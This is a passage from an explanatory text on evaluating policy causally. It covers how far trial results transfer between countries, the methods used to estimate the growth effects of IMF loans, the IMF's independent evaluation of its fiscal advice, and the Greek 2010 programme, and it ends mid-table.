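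Some programmes do work in many countries. Deaton and Cartwright discuss a package for very poor families that combined livestock, training and support with living costs. It produced similar gains in five of the six countries that tested it, but not in Honduras, where the chickens died. A separate trial in southern India found no benefit, because the control group had access to much the same help. Success in five countries is good evidence that the package can work under many conditions, and a planner could check beforehand for the causes of the two failures.

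A result may also stop holding in the same place when inflation rises, or when a developer updates the AI model that people consult.

### A weaker study from the right place

Lant Pritchett and Justin Sandefur, two development economists, think policymakers should often prefer a non-randomized study from their own country to a randomized trial from another. In a parable Sandefur wrote for the Center for Global Development, a consultant answers a minister's worries about her country's schools by citing a voucher trial in Colombia.

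Pritchett and Sandefur's first argument in *Context Matters for Size* is about consistency. They note that raw gaps between users and non-users vary greatly between countries. Suppose private school pupils score 0.6 standard deviations higher than state school pupils in one country and 0.1 higher in another, and a trial elsewhere puts the effect of private schooling at 0.2. Anyone who applies the trial's result to both countries must attribute the rest of each gap to selection bias, +0.4 in the first and −0.1 in the second. Private schools in the second country would therefore have to attract weaker pupils. This could be true, but people who apply trial results to other countries seldom defend it.

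The second argument, about accuracy, comes from *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015), which compared local studies without random assignment to randomized trials from other places. Across several policies, including microcredit, migration and schooling, the local studies had lower mean squared error, which counts both bias and random error.

The teaching programme from the previous calculation shows how this can happen. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of four ways to predict the effect at a new site.

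| Evidence | Calculation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One trial from another site | √(0.12² + 0.12² + 0.05²) | 0.18 |
| Average of 25 trials elsewhere | √(0.12² + 0.026²) | 0.12 |
| Local study with selection bias of 0.10 | √(0.10² + 0.05²) | 0.11 |
| Local study with selection bias of 0.20 | √(0.20² + 0.05²) | 0.21 |

The first row includes the variation between sites twice because both the tested site and the new one may be unusual. A single trial from another site is less accurate than a local study with moderate bias, but more accurate than one with severe bias.

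But nobody knows the bias of a local study in advance, and LaLonde's comparisons showed that it can be very large. Pritchett and Sandefur's comparison therefore justifies giving local evidence some weight, but not trusting any particular local study. A local trial avoids both errors when there is time and money for one. Sandefur also worked on the Kenyan trial.

### Which questions get asked

Martin Ravallion, a former research director at the World Bank, has argued since 2009 that enthusiasm for randomised trials distorts what economists study. Researchers can easily assign bed nets or school grants by lot, but cannot easily do the same with a port, a trade policy or a new tax system, though these may matter more for poverty. If donors pay mainly for randomised evidence, knowledge will accumulate about small programmes that reach individuals.

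James Heckman has long complained that economists report whatever effect a trial can estimate instead of the one a policymaker needs. He also pointed out that assigning places by lottery changes who takes part. In the official trial of a large American training programme, most of the local centres that evaluators approached refused to join, so the trial measured effects only at the centres that agreed, which may have been unusual.

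Defenders of trials can point to experiments on much bigger subjects than bed nets. Benjamin Olken studied corruption in road building in about 600 Indonesian villages. Telling a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would certainly check their project reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Researchers can therefore randomise some policies on infrastructure and corruption. Ravallion's point still holds for policies that cover a whole country at once, which economists have to study in other ways.

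### From pilot to national programme

Several leading experimenters have responded to failures like Kenya's by testing how to expand a programme. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues described one such effort in 2017. The Indian charity Pratham had raised test scores by grouping children by what they could already do instead of by age. When state governments trained ordinary teachers in the method, scores barely changed in the regular school day, because most teachers went back to the official curriculum. But government teachers raised scores with the same method in summer camps, so the teachers were not the obstacle.

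Pratham and the researchers then changed the delivery. In the state of Haryana, schools set aside an hour a day for the method and supervisors learned to support it, and Hindi scores rose by about 0.15 standard deviations. The larger gain, at least 0.6 standard deviations, still relied on Pratham's own staff, who led short intensive camps in government schools in Uttar Pradesh. The full sequence took more than a decade of trials and depended on a charity willing to publish its failures.

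Karthik Muralidharan and Paul Niehaus, also writing in 2017, recommended that trials start closer to the final programme, with a sample drawn from the whole population the policy would reach, delivery by the government, and assigned areas large enough to show effects on wages and prices. They had done this in Andhra Pradesh, where the state introduced biometric payment cards for a public works scheme in a random order across 157 sub-districts with about 19 million people. Payments became faster and less money went missing. Poor households' incomes also rose, mostly through earnings outside the scheme, because private employers had to compete with a public employer that now paid reliably. A trial that gave cards to some workers in a village but not their neighbours would have missed most of that gain.

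A trial on this scale needs a government that will accept a lottery and wait for the results. The Kenyan ministry accepted the lottery but hired 18,000 teachers before the pilot was half over.

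## IMF loans and growth: separating the programme from the crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which dates from 1944, lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency to pay for imports and debts. It has never assigned these emergency loans by lottery. *IMF Programs and Economic Growth* (Balima and Sokolova, 2020) reports that by the end of 2019 the IMF had lent to more than 150 countries through about 1,300 programmes. Economists have disagreed for decades about whether these programmes raise or lower growth in the borrowing countries.

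### Why these programmes are hard to evaluate

Governments usually turn to the IMF because their economies are in trouble, so slow growth during a programme may come from that trouble rather than the programme. Researchers also have few cases to study, since only about 20 programmes a year began between 1970 and 2013, many of them with governments that had borrowed before.

Each programme also has several parts. The Fund typically pays out a loan in instalments over six months to three years, and the government has to meet conditions to receive the next instalment. Some conditions are numerical targets, such as a limit on the budget deficit. Others name a particular reform, such as selling a state company. Romania's 2004 programme had 126 conditions, while Morocco's 2013 programme had four. The Fund's staff also give advice, and their approval may persuade other lenders to return. Most studies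 record only whether a country had a programme in a given year, so they estimate the combined effect of all these parts.

### Before and after

A before-and-after comparison wrongly assumes that growth would not have changed without the Fund. In *Are IMF Rescue Packages Effective?*, Kuruc (2021) finds that, on average, growth falls in the years before a rescue loan, reaches its lowest point around the time of the loan, and then recovers quickly. Growth also recovered after banking, currency and debt crises in which the Fund did not lend, though about a year later. This is the same problem as Ashenfelter's dip in evaluations of job training. An evaluator who takes the worst year as the starting point credits the Fund with the whole rebound, but may blame it for the crisis if the comparison starts from the good years before.

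### Matching

Other economists match countries by propensity score, the method that Dehejia and Wahba used for job trainees. If foreign reserves were all that mattered, they could pair Uganda in 1981, which had a programme, with Tanzania in 1983, which had none, because both had reserves worth about a tenth of a month's imports. Matching again assumes that the records include everything important, but they do not show how willing a government is to reform.

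Many programmes also have no good match. Ruben Atoyan and Patrick Conway had to leave out 105 of the 181 programme years in their data. The cases left out tend to be those where a programme was almost certain, such as very severe crises. Matching also gives unusually favourable results. *Selection Bias and the Output Costs of IMF Programs* tried four versions of matching and found no harm to growth with any of them. Balima and Sokolova calculate that matching produces estimates 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points higher than ordinary regression. This may be because matching corrects better for the crisis, or because it leaves out the programmes that did worst.

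Kuruc used a related method, the synthetic control. For each crisis with a programme, Kuruc combined several crises without one, in proportions that reproduced the country's growth over the preceding years. If output shrank by 4 percent in the crisis year, for example, an equal mix of a crisis with a 2 percent fall and one with a 6 percent fall would match it. In the 118 crises where this was possible, output was higher with a programme than in the matching mix for about five years. The gain peaked at 2.8 percent of GDP in the third year and was close to zero by the sixth. Programmes therefore seem to have sped up the recovery without changing the level that output eventually reached. The extra output added up to 8.7 percent of one year's GDP, while the loans averaged 3.3 percent of GDP.

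The Fund may, however, have chosen countries that were about to recover, since it is supposed to lend only to those that can repay. Kuruc found that the Fund's own past forecasts did little to predict which recoveries would be unusually strong, which makes this explanation less likely. Selection by governments could still explain some of the difference, because a government that acts decisively in a crisis may both ask for help sooner and recover faster.

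### Modelling the decision to join

In 2000 Adam Przeworski and James Vreeland tried to correct for influences that no record shows. Their model covers two decisions, the government's request and the Fund's approval. The logic is easier to follow with a single decision:

1. Use the records to estimate each country's probability p of being in a programme in a given year.
2. For countries that did join, calculate λ = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z), where Φ(z) = p. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is the height of the normal curve. λ measures how strong the unrecorded reasons for joining must have been. It is about 0.2 for a country with a 90 percent probability and 1.8 for one with a 10 percent probability, whose participation is much more surprising.
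3. Include λ in a regression that explains growth in programme years, and a matching term in a second regression for the other years. This shows whether the unrecorded reasons for joining go together with faster or slower growth.
4. Use the two regressions to predict every country's growth with and without a programme, and average the difference.

Przeworski and Vreeland found that programmes lowered growth while they lasted. Their correction depends on modelling the decisions to enter programmes properly, and on unrecorded influences following a normal distribution. In 2014 Muhammet Bas and Randall Stone used a model in which governments decide whether to apply partly based on how they expect the Fund to respond, and found that programmes raised growth by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

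### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable shifts who is treated but affects the outcome in no other way, as a lottery for access to a chatbot does. Without a lottery, researchers look for something that happens to work like one, and their calculation generalises the division by take-up:

Effect of a programme = difference in growth linked to the instrument ÷ difference in participation linked to the instrument

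In 2005, Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee used political ties, including how often a country votes with the major Western powers at the United Nations, to separate the effect of IMF loans from that of the crises that prompt them. Countries with close ties to the Fund's main shareholders get loans more easily. If, for example, these countries were in a programme in 45 percent of years and other countries in 35 percent, and the first group grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly, the estimated effect of a programme would be −0.1 ÷ 0.10 = −1 percentage point a year.

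This assumes that political ties affect growth only through the Fund. If they also bring trade that adds 0.05 points to growth, programmes must have reduced growth by 0.15 points, and the true effect is −1.5. The division turns an error of 0.05 into one of 0.5. Barro and Lee found that programmes reduced growth, and Axel Dreher found the same a year later with a similar method. Even if their instruments are sound, the result applies to programmes that countries got because of their political ties, which may be worse than programmes granted on economic grounds.

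### An instrument made from the Fund's own finances

Valentin Lang proposed a different instrument in 2016, which Thomas Stubbs and co-authors later adopted and extended. It combines the Fund's finances with each country's habit of borrowing:

1. For each country, calculate the share of years it spent in a programme over the whole period studied.
2. For each year, calculate the Fund's liquidity ratio, which is its usable money divided by what it could have to pay out at short notice. The Fund lends more readily when this ratio is high.
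3. Multiply the country's share by the logarithm of that year's ratio. The product is the instrument.
4. Use the instrument to predict participation, with a separate constant for every country and every year. The country constants remove permanent differences between frequent and rare borrowers, and the year constants remove anything that affects all countries equally.
5. Estimate how the outcome varies with predicted participation, again with both sets of constants.

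In effect, this is difference-in-differences. Suppose that when the Fund has plenty of money, participation rises by 20 percentage points and growth by 0.20 points among frequent borrowers, while participation rises by 4 points and growth by 0.36 points among rare ones. Participation then rises by 16 points more among frequent borrowers and growth by 0.16 points less, so the estimated effect of a programme on growth is −0.16 ÷ 0.16 = −1 percentage point.

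A world crisis may hurt frequent borrowers more than other countries. The Fund's liquidity changes when many countries borrow at once, and the year constants remove only the part of a shock that all countries share. The estimate would then include some of the crisis's damage, or the recovery from it, as an effect of programmes. Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett have also warned that slow swings in two series can line up by chance. Stubbs and co-authors looked for such patterns and found none. They add that the Fund's governors review its resources every five years, regardless of conditions in any one borrower. But their data contain only 25 yearly values of the liquidity ratio, so many unrelated trends could resemble it. The estimate also applies to programmes that depend on the Fund having money to spare, which may not include its biggest rescues.

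### Separating conditions and advice from the money

Stubbs and co-authors used the method to separate the effect of loan conditions from that of the loan, advice and approval that come with them. Because the Fund tends to attach more conditions when its money is scarce, they built a second instrument from each country's average number of conditions. In 132 developing countries between 1990 and 2014, each additional binding condition lowered government spending on education by roughly 0.05 to 0.08 percent of GDP. For a country with the average of 10.6 conditions, the lower figure implies a cut of about 0.5 percent of GDP, compared with average education spending of 4.4 percent. They could not detect any combined effect of the loan, advice and approval. When they also counted non-binding conditions, they could no longer distinguish the effect of conditions from zero. Their measure also counts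 easy and painful conditions equally.

Newiak and Willems (2017), in *Evaluating the Impact of Non-Financial IMF Programs Using the Synthetic Control Method*, studied the Policy Support Instrument, which the Fund has offered to some poor countries since 2005. It is a programme with targets, reviews and formal approval but no loan. Seven African countries had used one by 2017. Newiak and Willems compared each with a weighted mix drawn from 39 developing countries that had no IMF programme. Income per person grew faster in all seven countries than in their comparison mixes, typically by about 1 percentage point a year. The gap ranged from 0.5 points in Cabo Verde to 3.0 in Nigeria. Inflation was lower than in the comparison mix in six of the seven.

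These countries were not in crisis, which removes the worst source of bias. But the Fund gives this kind of approval to governments whose policies it already considers sound, and their economies might have grown faster than their neighbours' anyway. Three of the seven also had an IMF loan for part of the time. When Newiak and Willems applied the method to countries without a programme, they found a large "effect" in Namibia too. They also had too few good comparisons to calculate meaningful p-values. Both worked for the Fund. Even if the gain is real, it could come from the advice, the discipline of regular reviews, or foreign investors who trust the Fund's approval. Foreign investment rose in most of the seven, but total investment did not clearly change.

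### 994 estimates from 36 studies

In a meta-analysis, Balima and Sokolova combined 994 estimates of how IMF programmes affect growth, drawn from 36 studies, and tried to explain why they differ. The average was a gain of 0.36 percentage points a year, but the median was only 0.04. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from −1.5 to 2.7. Estimates from papers with at least one IMF employee as an author averaged 1.03, though much of that gap may be due to the methods used and the programmes covered in those papers.

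The average depends heavily on whether one gives equal weight to each estimate or to each study. One study in the collection supplies 74 estimates with a mean of 1.37, and another supplies two with a mean of −0.74. Averaging all 76 estimates gives 1.32, while averaging the two studies gives 0.32. Estimates from variations on the same data are not independent. When Balima and Sokolova gave each study equal weight, their overall average fell from 0.36 to 0.21.

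Fernández Salguero (2026), in *IMF Programs and Growth*, reanalysed the same data with the study as the unit of analysis. The results depend on the correlation between the errors of estimates from the same study. This correlation is unknown, so Fernández Salguero tried several values, treating 0.5 as moderate, and also graded how well each study dealt with selection bias. The table shows the average effect on yearly growth, in percentage points.

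| What counts as one result | Assumed correlation | Studies | Average effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each estimate | None | 36 | +0.257 | 0.200 to 0.313 |
| Each study | 0 | 36 | +0.163 | −0.046 to 0.371 |
| Each study | 0.5 | 36 | +0.095 | −0.075 to 0.264 |
| Each study | 0.8 | 36 | +0.062 | −0.082 to 0.206 |
| Each study, most credible designs only | 0.5 | 5 | −0.011 | −0.083 to 0.062 |

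The central result, in the third row, is a gain of about a tenth of a point, which chance could easily explain. This does not show that programmes have no effect, because the interval includes a gain of a quarter of a point a year, which would make an economy about 2.5 percent larger after a decade.

Fernández Salguero also tested for publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals favour some results over others. If they favour clear gains, a small and imprecise study will appear in print only when it happens to find a large one, so published effects will be larger where standard errors are larger. One correction fits the line

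Estimate = α + γ × standard error

and takes α, the value the line predicts for a study with no sampling error, as the corrected effect. Here α is 0.017, with a standard error of the same size. Balima and Sokolova, by contrast, had found no consistent sign of publication bias. The correction can mislead when true effects differ between studies, as they almost certainly do here.

In both papers, about a fifth of the estimates measure the effect of a larger loan relative to GDP, not of having a programme. These estimates can be small and precise simply because of their units, so a method that favours precise estimates will then pull the average towards zero. The credibility grades also rest on one person's judgement. The reanalysis is therefore a good reason to distrust the average gain of 0.36, but a weaker reason to believe that the average effect is zero.

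### The Fund's own evaluators

*Cross-Country Analysis of Program Design and Growth Outcomes* (Kim, Atsebi and colleagues, 2021), published by the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, covers 152 countries between 2008 and 2019. It combines a model of which countries enter a programme with a model of what drives growth, so that the estimate is sound if either model is right. Completed programmes raised growth by 0.7 percentage points a year on average, and by 1.1 points in the poorest countries, which borrow on easier terms.

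Restricting the analysis to completed programmes is questionable, because countries are more likely to complete a programme when their economy is doing well. More than a third of the 131 programmes in the wider evaluation went off track. With these included, the estimated gain was 0.6 points overall, 0.7 in the poorest countries and 0.3 in the others. These lower figures are more relevant to a government about to sign, because it does not know whether it will complete the programme.

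Another of their findings has the same problem. Outside the poorest countries, programmes with well-implemented reforms raised growth by 0.9 points, and those with poorly implemented reforms lowered it by 0.4. The reforms may explain the difference, but growth also makes reforms easier to carry out. Kuruc, who looked only at crises, found no link between the number or strictness of conditions and a programme's success. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office considers its own results strong support for the programmes, although it calls the wider literature inconclusive.

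### Health, poverty and public services

The findings on social outcomes are more negative than those on growth. *The effects of International Monetary Fund programs* (Fernández Salguero, 2025) reviews 53 studies, many of which link programmes to greater inequality, more tuberculosis, higher child mortality or a larger informal economy. In one study of post-communist countries, programmes were associated with a 16.6 percent rise in deaths from tuberculosis. A smaller group of studies found no harm. Some, including work by the Fund's staff, found that programmes increased spending on health and education in poor countries.

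The review concludes that the more rigorous studies tend to find harm, partly because it rates most studies that use instrumental variables as having a low risk of bias and those that use matching as having a higher risk. The 2026 reanalysis, by the same author, says that "a method label is not a validity certificate". Lang's study of inequality and several later ones also use the Fund's liquidity as an instrument. If that instrument is flawed, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent studies.

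The evidence of harm still deserves weight because IMF programmes could plausibly cause it. Limits on the public wage bill can stop a government from hiring nurses and teachers, and some programmes explicitly required job cuts, such as Bulgaria's in 2006, which required the loss of at least 5,500 jobs in education. But a government that has run out of money may also cut these jobs without the Fund, so the studies have to separate the effects of the programme from those of the crisis.

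### What a finance minister can learn

A minister deciding whether to sign can disregard claims that the slump during other countries' programmes, or the recovery after them, proves what the Fund did. The best available comparison suggests that, in an acute crisis, a loan brings the recovery forward by about a year but leaves output much the same after six years. An earlier recovery can matter a great deal to people who would otherwise lose their jobs, even if the loan adds nothing to long-run growth.

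The minister cannot learn from these studies what a programme would do in one particular country. Their results differ by far more than chance would explain. Based on the figures in the 2026 reanalysis, another study like the existing 36 could be expected to report an average effect anywhere between about −0.7 and +0.9 points a year, and effects in single countries must vary more than these averages do. The studies also don't compare the programme on offer with the minister's actual alternatives, which might be default, a loan from a friendly government, or the same budget cuts without the money.

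Ministers can bargain over the conditions, however, and the evidence on these is somewhat more useful. There is little evidence that more conditions produce more growth, and some evidence that they reduce spending on schools. A minister could reasonably ask for fewer conditions and for explicit protection of health and education budgets. Past programmes often set minimum levels for social spending, but governments missed these far more often than their deficit targets.

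## IMF policy advice: judging recommendations made to one country at a time

Studies of IMF loans can average over hundreds of programmes, but much of the Fund's advice comes without a loan and concerns one country in one year. A team of IMF economists regularly visits each member country, meets its officials and writes a report that may recommend, for example, a smaller budget deficit. Economists call these visits Article IV consultations, after the clause of the Fund's founding treaty that requires them. The government can ignore the report, and another country is seldom similar enough to show what different advice would have led to.

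An evaluator can ask whether the advice was sound given what people knew at the time, whether the government followed it, and whether things turned out well. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. A government may follow sound advice and still fall into recession because export prices collapse, or follow poor advice and prosper because they rise.

### An evaluator inside the institution

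The Fund set up its Independent Evaluation Office in 2001. The dispute over the Millennium Villages later showed how easily a programme's promoters can overlook errors in their own favour, and an office inside the institution it judges faces a similar danger. The office's rules are meant to reduce that danger. Under the *Evaluation Policy of the Independent Evaluation Office* (2025), the Fund's Executive Board, which represents member governments, appoints the director for a single six-year term. The director cannot join the Fund's regular staff afterwards, so has no career there to protect. Most of the office's full-time employees come from outside the Fund. The director chooses the topics and methods. Fund staff must give the office almost any document it requests and must accept interviews, which the office arranges without telling their managers.

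This independence has limits. The Board approves the office's budget and can dismiss the director. It also decides which recommendations to endorse, and the rules count a Board member who does not comment on one as supporting the Fund's management. The office must avoid interfering with current programmes, and its evaluations have taken about 23 months on average over the past decade. In *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability*, an outside panel (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024) found that the office had earned a reputation for rigour, but urged it to start some evaluations early enough for the Fund to change course. The 2025 policy adopts this suggestion.

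The office is independent, but that does not tell it what would have happened without the Fund's advice. It relies mainly on triangulation, collecting evidence on the same question from sources with different weaknesses. An official may be too polite in an interview, and a published report may leave out what the Fund's team said in private. A finding that appears in both is more credible. The office also uses surveys, country case studies, statistical analysis and, more recently, large language models that classify the text of staff reports.

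Many evaluations also use a "theory of change", a written account of the steps by which an activity should lead to its goal. Bal Gündüz, in *Gaining Traction*, sets one out for the office's own work. An evaluation should change what the Fund's staff learn and do, which should improve their advice, then members' policies, and finally growth and stability. Bal Gündüz acknowledges that changes in growth and stability are harder to attribute to an evaluation than the earlier steps are, because many other things affect a country's economy. The same is true of the Fund's advice. An evaluator can often find out why a finance ministry rewrote a tax law, but will struggle to say what the law added to growth five years later.

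### The 2025 evaluation of fiscal advice

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy*, published in December 2025, covers advice on taxes, spending and public debt between 2008 and 2023. The evaluators asked whether the Fund's general advice had kept up with events and research, whether its teams had adapted that advice to each country, and whether they had considered long-term needs such as growth and public services. They also checked whether countries in similar circumstances received similar advice. These are all process measures, and the evaluators did not try to estimate whether countries did better as a result of taking the advice.

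The evaluators read reports from six periods on 35 countries and two currency unions. They interviewed Fund staff, national officials and outside experts, and surveyed both governments and the heads of the Fund's country teams. They also had a language model classify the advice in every Article IV report from 1998 to 2023 by whether it recommended tightening or loosening the budget. This let them check impressions from the interviews against the full record.

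Their overall judgement was favourable. The Fund called for government stimulus early in the 2008 financial crisis, although it had long been sceptical of such measures. Its advice to individual countries was more cautious. In 2009, 40 to 60 percent of reports on emerging and low-income countries still recommended tightening. This advice may have been justified, because a government that cannot borrow cannot run a larger deficit. But in about half of the sampled countries, recent reports contained little or no explanation of the direction and size of the short-term advice, so it is hard to tell whether the Fund recommended tightening because of a country's circumstances or out of habit.

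A statistical analysis showed that the advice depended significantly on the educational background of the person leading the country team, even after allowing for economic conditions. This is evidence about the quality of the advice even without data on outcomes, because if two countries in the same position receive different advice, at most one of them can have received the best advice.

### Did governments act on it?

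Many Article IV reports contain a table of progress on earlier recommendations. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office used these tables to calculate that governments had fully carried out 16 percent of recommendations and partly carried out 61 percent. The Fund's own staff fill in the tables, and "some progress" can mean very little. In the survey, fewer than 60 percent of governments said they acted on the Fund's fiscal advice at least half the time. This figure is not directly comparable with those from the tables, because it is a share of governments rather than of recommendations, although the evaluators treat it as a lower rate of implementation.

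Neither figure shows how much the advice changed what governments did. If governments at least partly carry out 77 of 100 recommendations but had already planned 60 of those measures, the advice can have changed at most 17 decisions. An adviser can also raise the share carried out by recommending what ministers already intend to do. According to the evaluators, advice that allows for politics is more likely to be useful to a government but may be too modest, while advice based on economics alone may not be carried out. Ninety percent of the Fund's team leaders thought their advice took account of political and administrative limits, but fewer than half of the governments agreed.

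Agreement is an even weaker sign of influence. In the survey, 73 percent of governments said they agreed with the Fund's medium-term budget advice always or more than half the time. The Fund usually advised reducing deficits, yet public debt kept rising. Some governments may have agreed and then done nothing, but the pandemic and falling exchange rates also pushed up debt.

Kristalina Georgieva, the Fund's managing director, fully accepted the evaluation's recommendations to give clearer budget advice and to make more use of the Fund's analytical tools. She gave qualified support to the other two, on debt risks and on the trade-offs in long-term spending. She warned in her reply that a period of exceptional crises may be a poor guide to normal times. She also argued that a heavily indebted country at risk of losing its lenders has no real choice between stimulus and sound finances, because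 it cannot pay for stimulus without sound finances.

Outside critics saw the evaluation as support for their complaints. The Bretton Woods Project's *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* argues that the Fund too often puts deficit reduction ahead of other goals in poorer countries. Campaigners quoted there want the Fund to study systematically how its recommendations affect rich and poor people. When the evaluators proposed something similar, Georgieva replied that such work would first have to justify its cost. The evaluation supports the complaint that many reports neglected these effects. It cannot show whether the recommended cuts did more harm than good, because nobody estimated what would have happened without them.

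### Checking the forecasts behind the advice

The Fund's budget advice usually comes with a forecast. If it recommends cuts and predicts 2 percent growth with them, anyone can check the prediction once the country has made them. The check doesn't require knowing what would have happened without the cuts, because the forecast is about Y(1), the outcome with the policy. One miss means little, since a war or an oil shock can ruin a good forecast. Across many countries, however, the misses should not follow a pattern that forecasters could have predicted from what they knew at the time.

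Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, looked for such a pattern. Olivier Blanchard was the Fund's chief economist at the time. For a group of European countries, they compared growth over 2010 and 2011 with forecasts made in early 2010, and fitted the line

Actual growth − forecast growth = α + β × planned tightening

Planned tightening is the expected improvement in the government's budget balance as a percentage of GDP, adjusted for the state of the economy. The constant α captures anything that made growth differ from the forecast by the same amount in every country. If forecasters had allowed correctly for the effects of tightening, β would be zero. The estimate was about −1.1, so each additional 1 percent of GDP in planned tightening was associated with growth about 1.1 percentage points lower, relative to forecast, over the two years.

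The natural explanation is that forecasters underestimated the fiscal multiplier, which is the output lost for each unit of tightening. Call the multiplier they assumed m₀, the true one m, and planned tightening T. If growth without any tightening would have been g, then:

- Forecast growth = g − m₀T
- Actual growth = g − mT
- Forecast error = (m₀ − m)T, so β = m₀ − m

If forecasters assumed a multiplier of 0.5, a β of −1.1 implies a true multiplier of 1.6. A hypothetical country plans to tighten by 3 percent of GDP and would otherwise grow by 3.5 percent over two years. The forecasters subtract 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points and predict growth of 2 percent. The tightening actually lowers growth by 1.6 × 3 = 4.8 points, and the economy shrinks by 1.3 percent. The forecast is too high by 3.3 points, or 1.1 points for each point of tightening.

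According to CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, suggested that the result depended on including Greece. Greece had both very large cuts and a very large forecast error, and one extreme case can change the slope of a line fitted to a small number of countries.

Selection bias is a deeper problem, because the countries that planned the largest cuts often had the weakest banks and the most nervous lenders. If those troubles grew worse than expected, growth would have fallen short in the same countries even if the forecasters had used the right multiplier. The test can therefore show without a counterfactual that the forecasts were systematically wrong, but identifying the cause requires one. Countries may also have tightened more than planned, which would make the multiplier look larger than it was.

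Blanchard and Leigh also found a weaker relationship in later years. They suggest that forecasters had learned from their mistakes and that the multiplier itself had probably fallen. A multiplier estimated in the worst years of a crisis is therefore a poor guide to calmer years. A large multiplier also doesn't prove that advice to cut was wrong, since a government that cannot borrow may have to cut even if that shrinks the economy.

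The Fund later gave its economists a tool that flags implausible multipliers, but the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that they often ignored it. In the 2022 or 2023 reports on six rich countries, including France, Germany, Japan and the United States, the main forecast seemed to assume that tightening would not reduce growth at all, and the staff did not explain why. An evaluator could have criticised that reasoning before any growth figures arrived.

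### Greece in 2010

In May 2010 Greece could no longer borrow from private lenders at rates it could afford, and it accepted €110 billion in emergency loans, including €30 billion from the IMF. In return it agreed to cut spending, raise taxes and reform its labour and product markets. Greece needed the money, so it was less free to refuse than a country receiving ordinary advice. But the case is unusually useful because *Greece* (2013), a review by IMF staff, later criticised the reasoning behind the programme. The table compares some of the programme's projections with what happened.

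| | Projected in May 2010 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GDP from 2009 to 2012 | −5.5% | −17% |
| Unemployment in 2012 | 15% | 25% |
| Improvement in the budget balance before interest, 2009 to 2011 | 7.7% of GDP | 8.1% of GDP |
| Return to borrowing from private lenders | 2012 | Not achieved |
| Reduction of debt owed to private lenders | None | March 2012 |

The programme did not turn out as its designers had hoped, but that does not make the 17 percent fall its treatment effect. The reviewers argue that a default in 2010 would have forced Greece to balance its budget, excluding interest payments, almost immediately, and would most likely have caused an even deeper slump. This is plausible, but immediate default is a very unfavourable alternative to compare the programme with. The reviewers also say that reducing the debt at the outset would have been better for Greece, though its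 euro area partners would not accept it.

Greece followed the budget part of the plan, slightly exceeding its target despite the recession, and passed a major pension reform. It did much less to sell state companies or open protected professions to competition, and it delayed implementing some of the new laws. The outcome is therefore a poor test of the full package, although the reviewers believe the Fund should have been more doubtful that Greece could carry it out.

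It is harder to judge whether the advice was sound in 2010. The programme assumed a multiplier of 0.5, even though staff knew that Greece could not devalue its currency to offset some of the harm. Later versions assumed about 1. The plan was to tighten by 10.3 percent of GDP between 2009 and 2011, adjusted for the recession, which at a multiplier of 0.5 lowers GDP by about 5 percent. The actual tightening was 12.7 percent, which at a multiplier of 1 lowers GDP by about 13 percent. By this rough calculation, the 7.5-point difference would account for about two thirds of the 11.5-point error in the GDP projection. Stalled reforms, political turmoil and talk of Greece leaving the euro could explain much of the rest.

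### Judging a decision after the result is known

Knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. People who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who had not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

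An evaluator can reduce the bias by relying on what people wrote before the outcome. The Fund's growth forecast for Greece is partly excusable when compared with others made at the time. Its economists expected GDP to fall by 4 percent in 2010 and 2.6 percent in 2011, while the average private forecaster in May 2010 expected falls of 3.6 and 1.6 percent. The Fund was too optimistic, but less so than most forecasters with similar information.

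The records on debt give more grounds for criticism. Fund rules allowed a loan of this size only if the country's debt was sustainable with "high probability", and staff could not say that it was. *Living with Rules* (Schadler 2016), a background paper for the Independent Evaluation Office, places their assessment before the loan's approval, so the doubt did not come from hindsight. The programme's calculations showed that a combination of fairly mild shocks could push debt above 220 percent of GDP by 2020. At the meeting where it approved the loan, the Board added an exception to the rule for cases where a crisis might spread to other countries.

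The IMF reviewers also list a dozen commentators who predicted in 2010 that Greece would default or have to restructure its debt. This is weaker evidence than the staff's own doubts, because a list compiled afterwards will naturally include people who turned out to be right. A fair test would also count those who predicted the opposite.

Who does the judging also matters. Three of the review's seven authors worked in the Fund's European department, which handles its work on Greece. They were frank about the multiplier and the debt, but found it hard to argue for slower budget cuts because these would have required even larger loans. The Independent Evaluation Office examined the programmes in Greece, Ireland and Portugal in 2016, and one of its lessons was to avoid budget cuts that excessively deepen a recession. The two judgements are compatible if lenders could have offered more money.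 People inside a negotiation may be more inclined to treat its political limits as fixed.

### Tracing each step

Process tracing is a way to investigate cause and effect in a single case. The evaluator writes out the proposed causal chain, then asks what evidence each link would have left if it were true, and how likely the same evidence would be if the link were false.

Suppose the Fund recommends a law limiting budget deficits, and the government later passes one. If officials settled on the plan before they received the advice, the advice did not lead to the law. If they received the advice first, that is only weak evidence that it did. An unusual clause from the Fund's report that appears in the law, but in no earlier draft of the law, would be stronger evidence. If the evaluator initially thinks the advice is as likely to have mattered as not, and expects to find such a clause 60 percent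 of the time when advice matters and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't, finding one raises the odds that the advice mattered to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86 percent. These percentages are judgements, but writing them down lets other people challenge them.

The Fund's record on such laws is mixed, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office. Its advice supported a successful reform in Jamaica, but the Bahamas passed a law that differed from what the Fund's experts had recommended. That difference is evidence that the Fund did not determine the law's details, though its advice might still have prompted the government to act.

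The same approach helps assess a common account of the Greek programme, in which the Fund underestimated the damage from budget cuts, so it believed the debt was safe and therefore lent without insisting on a debt reduction.

| Link in the story | What the records show |
|---|---|
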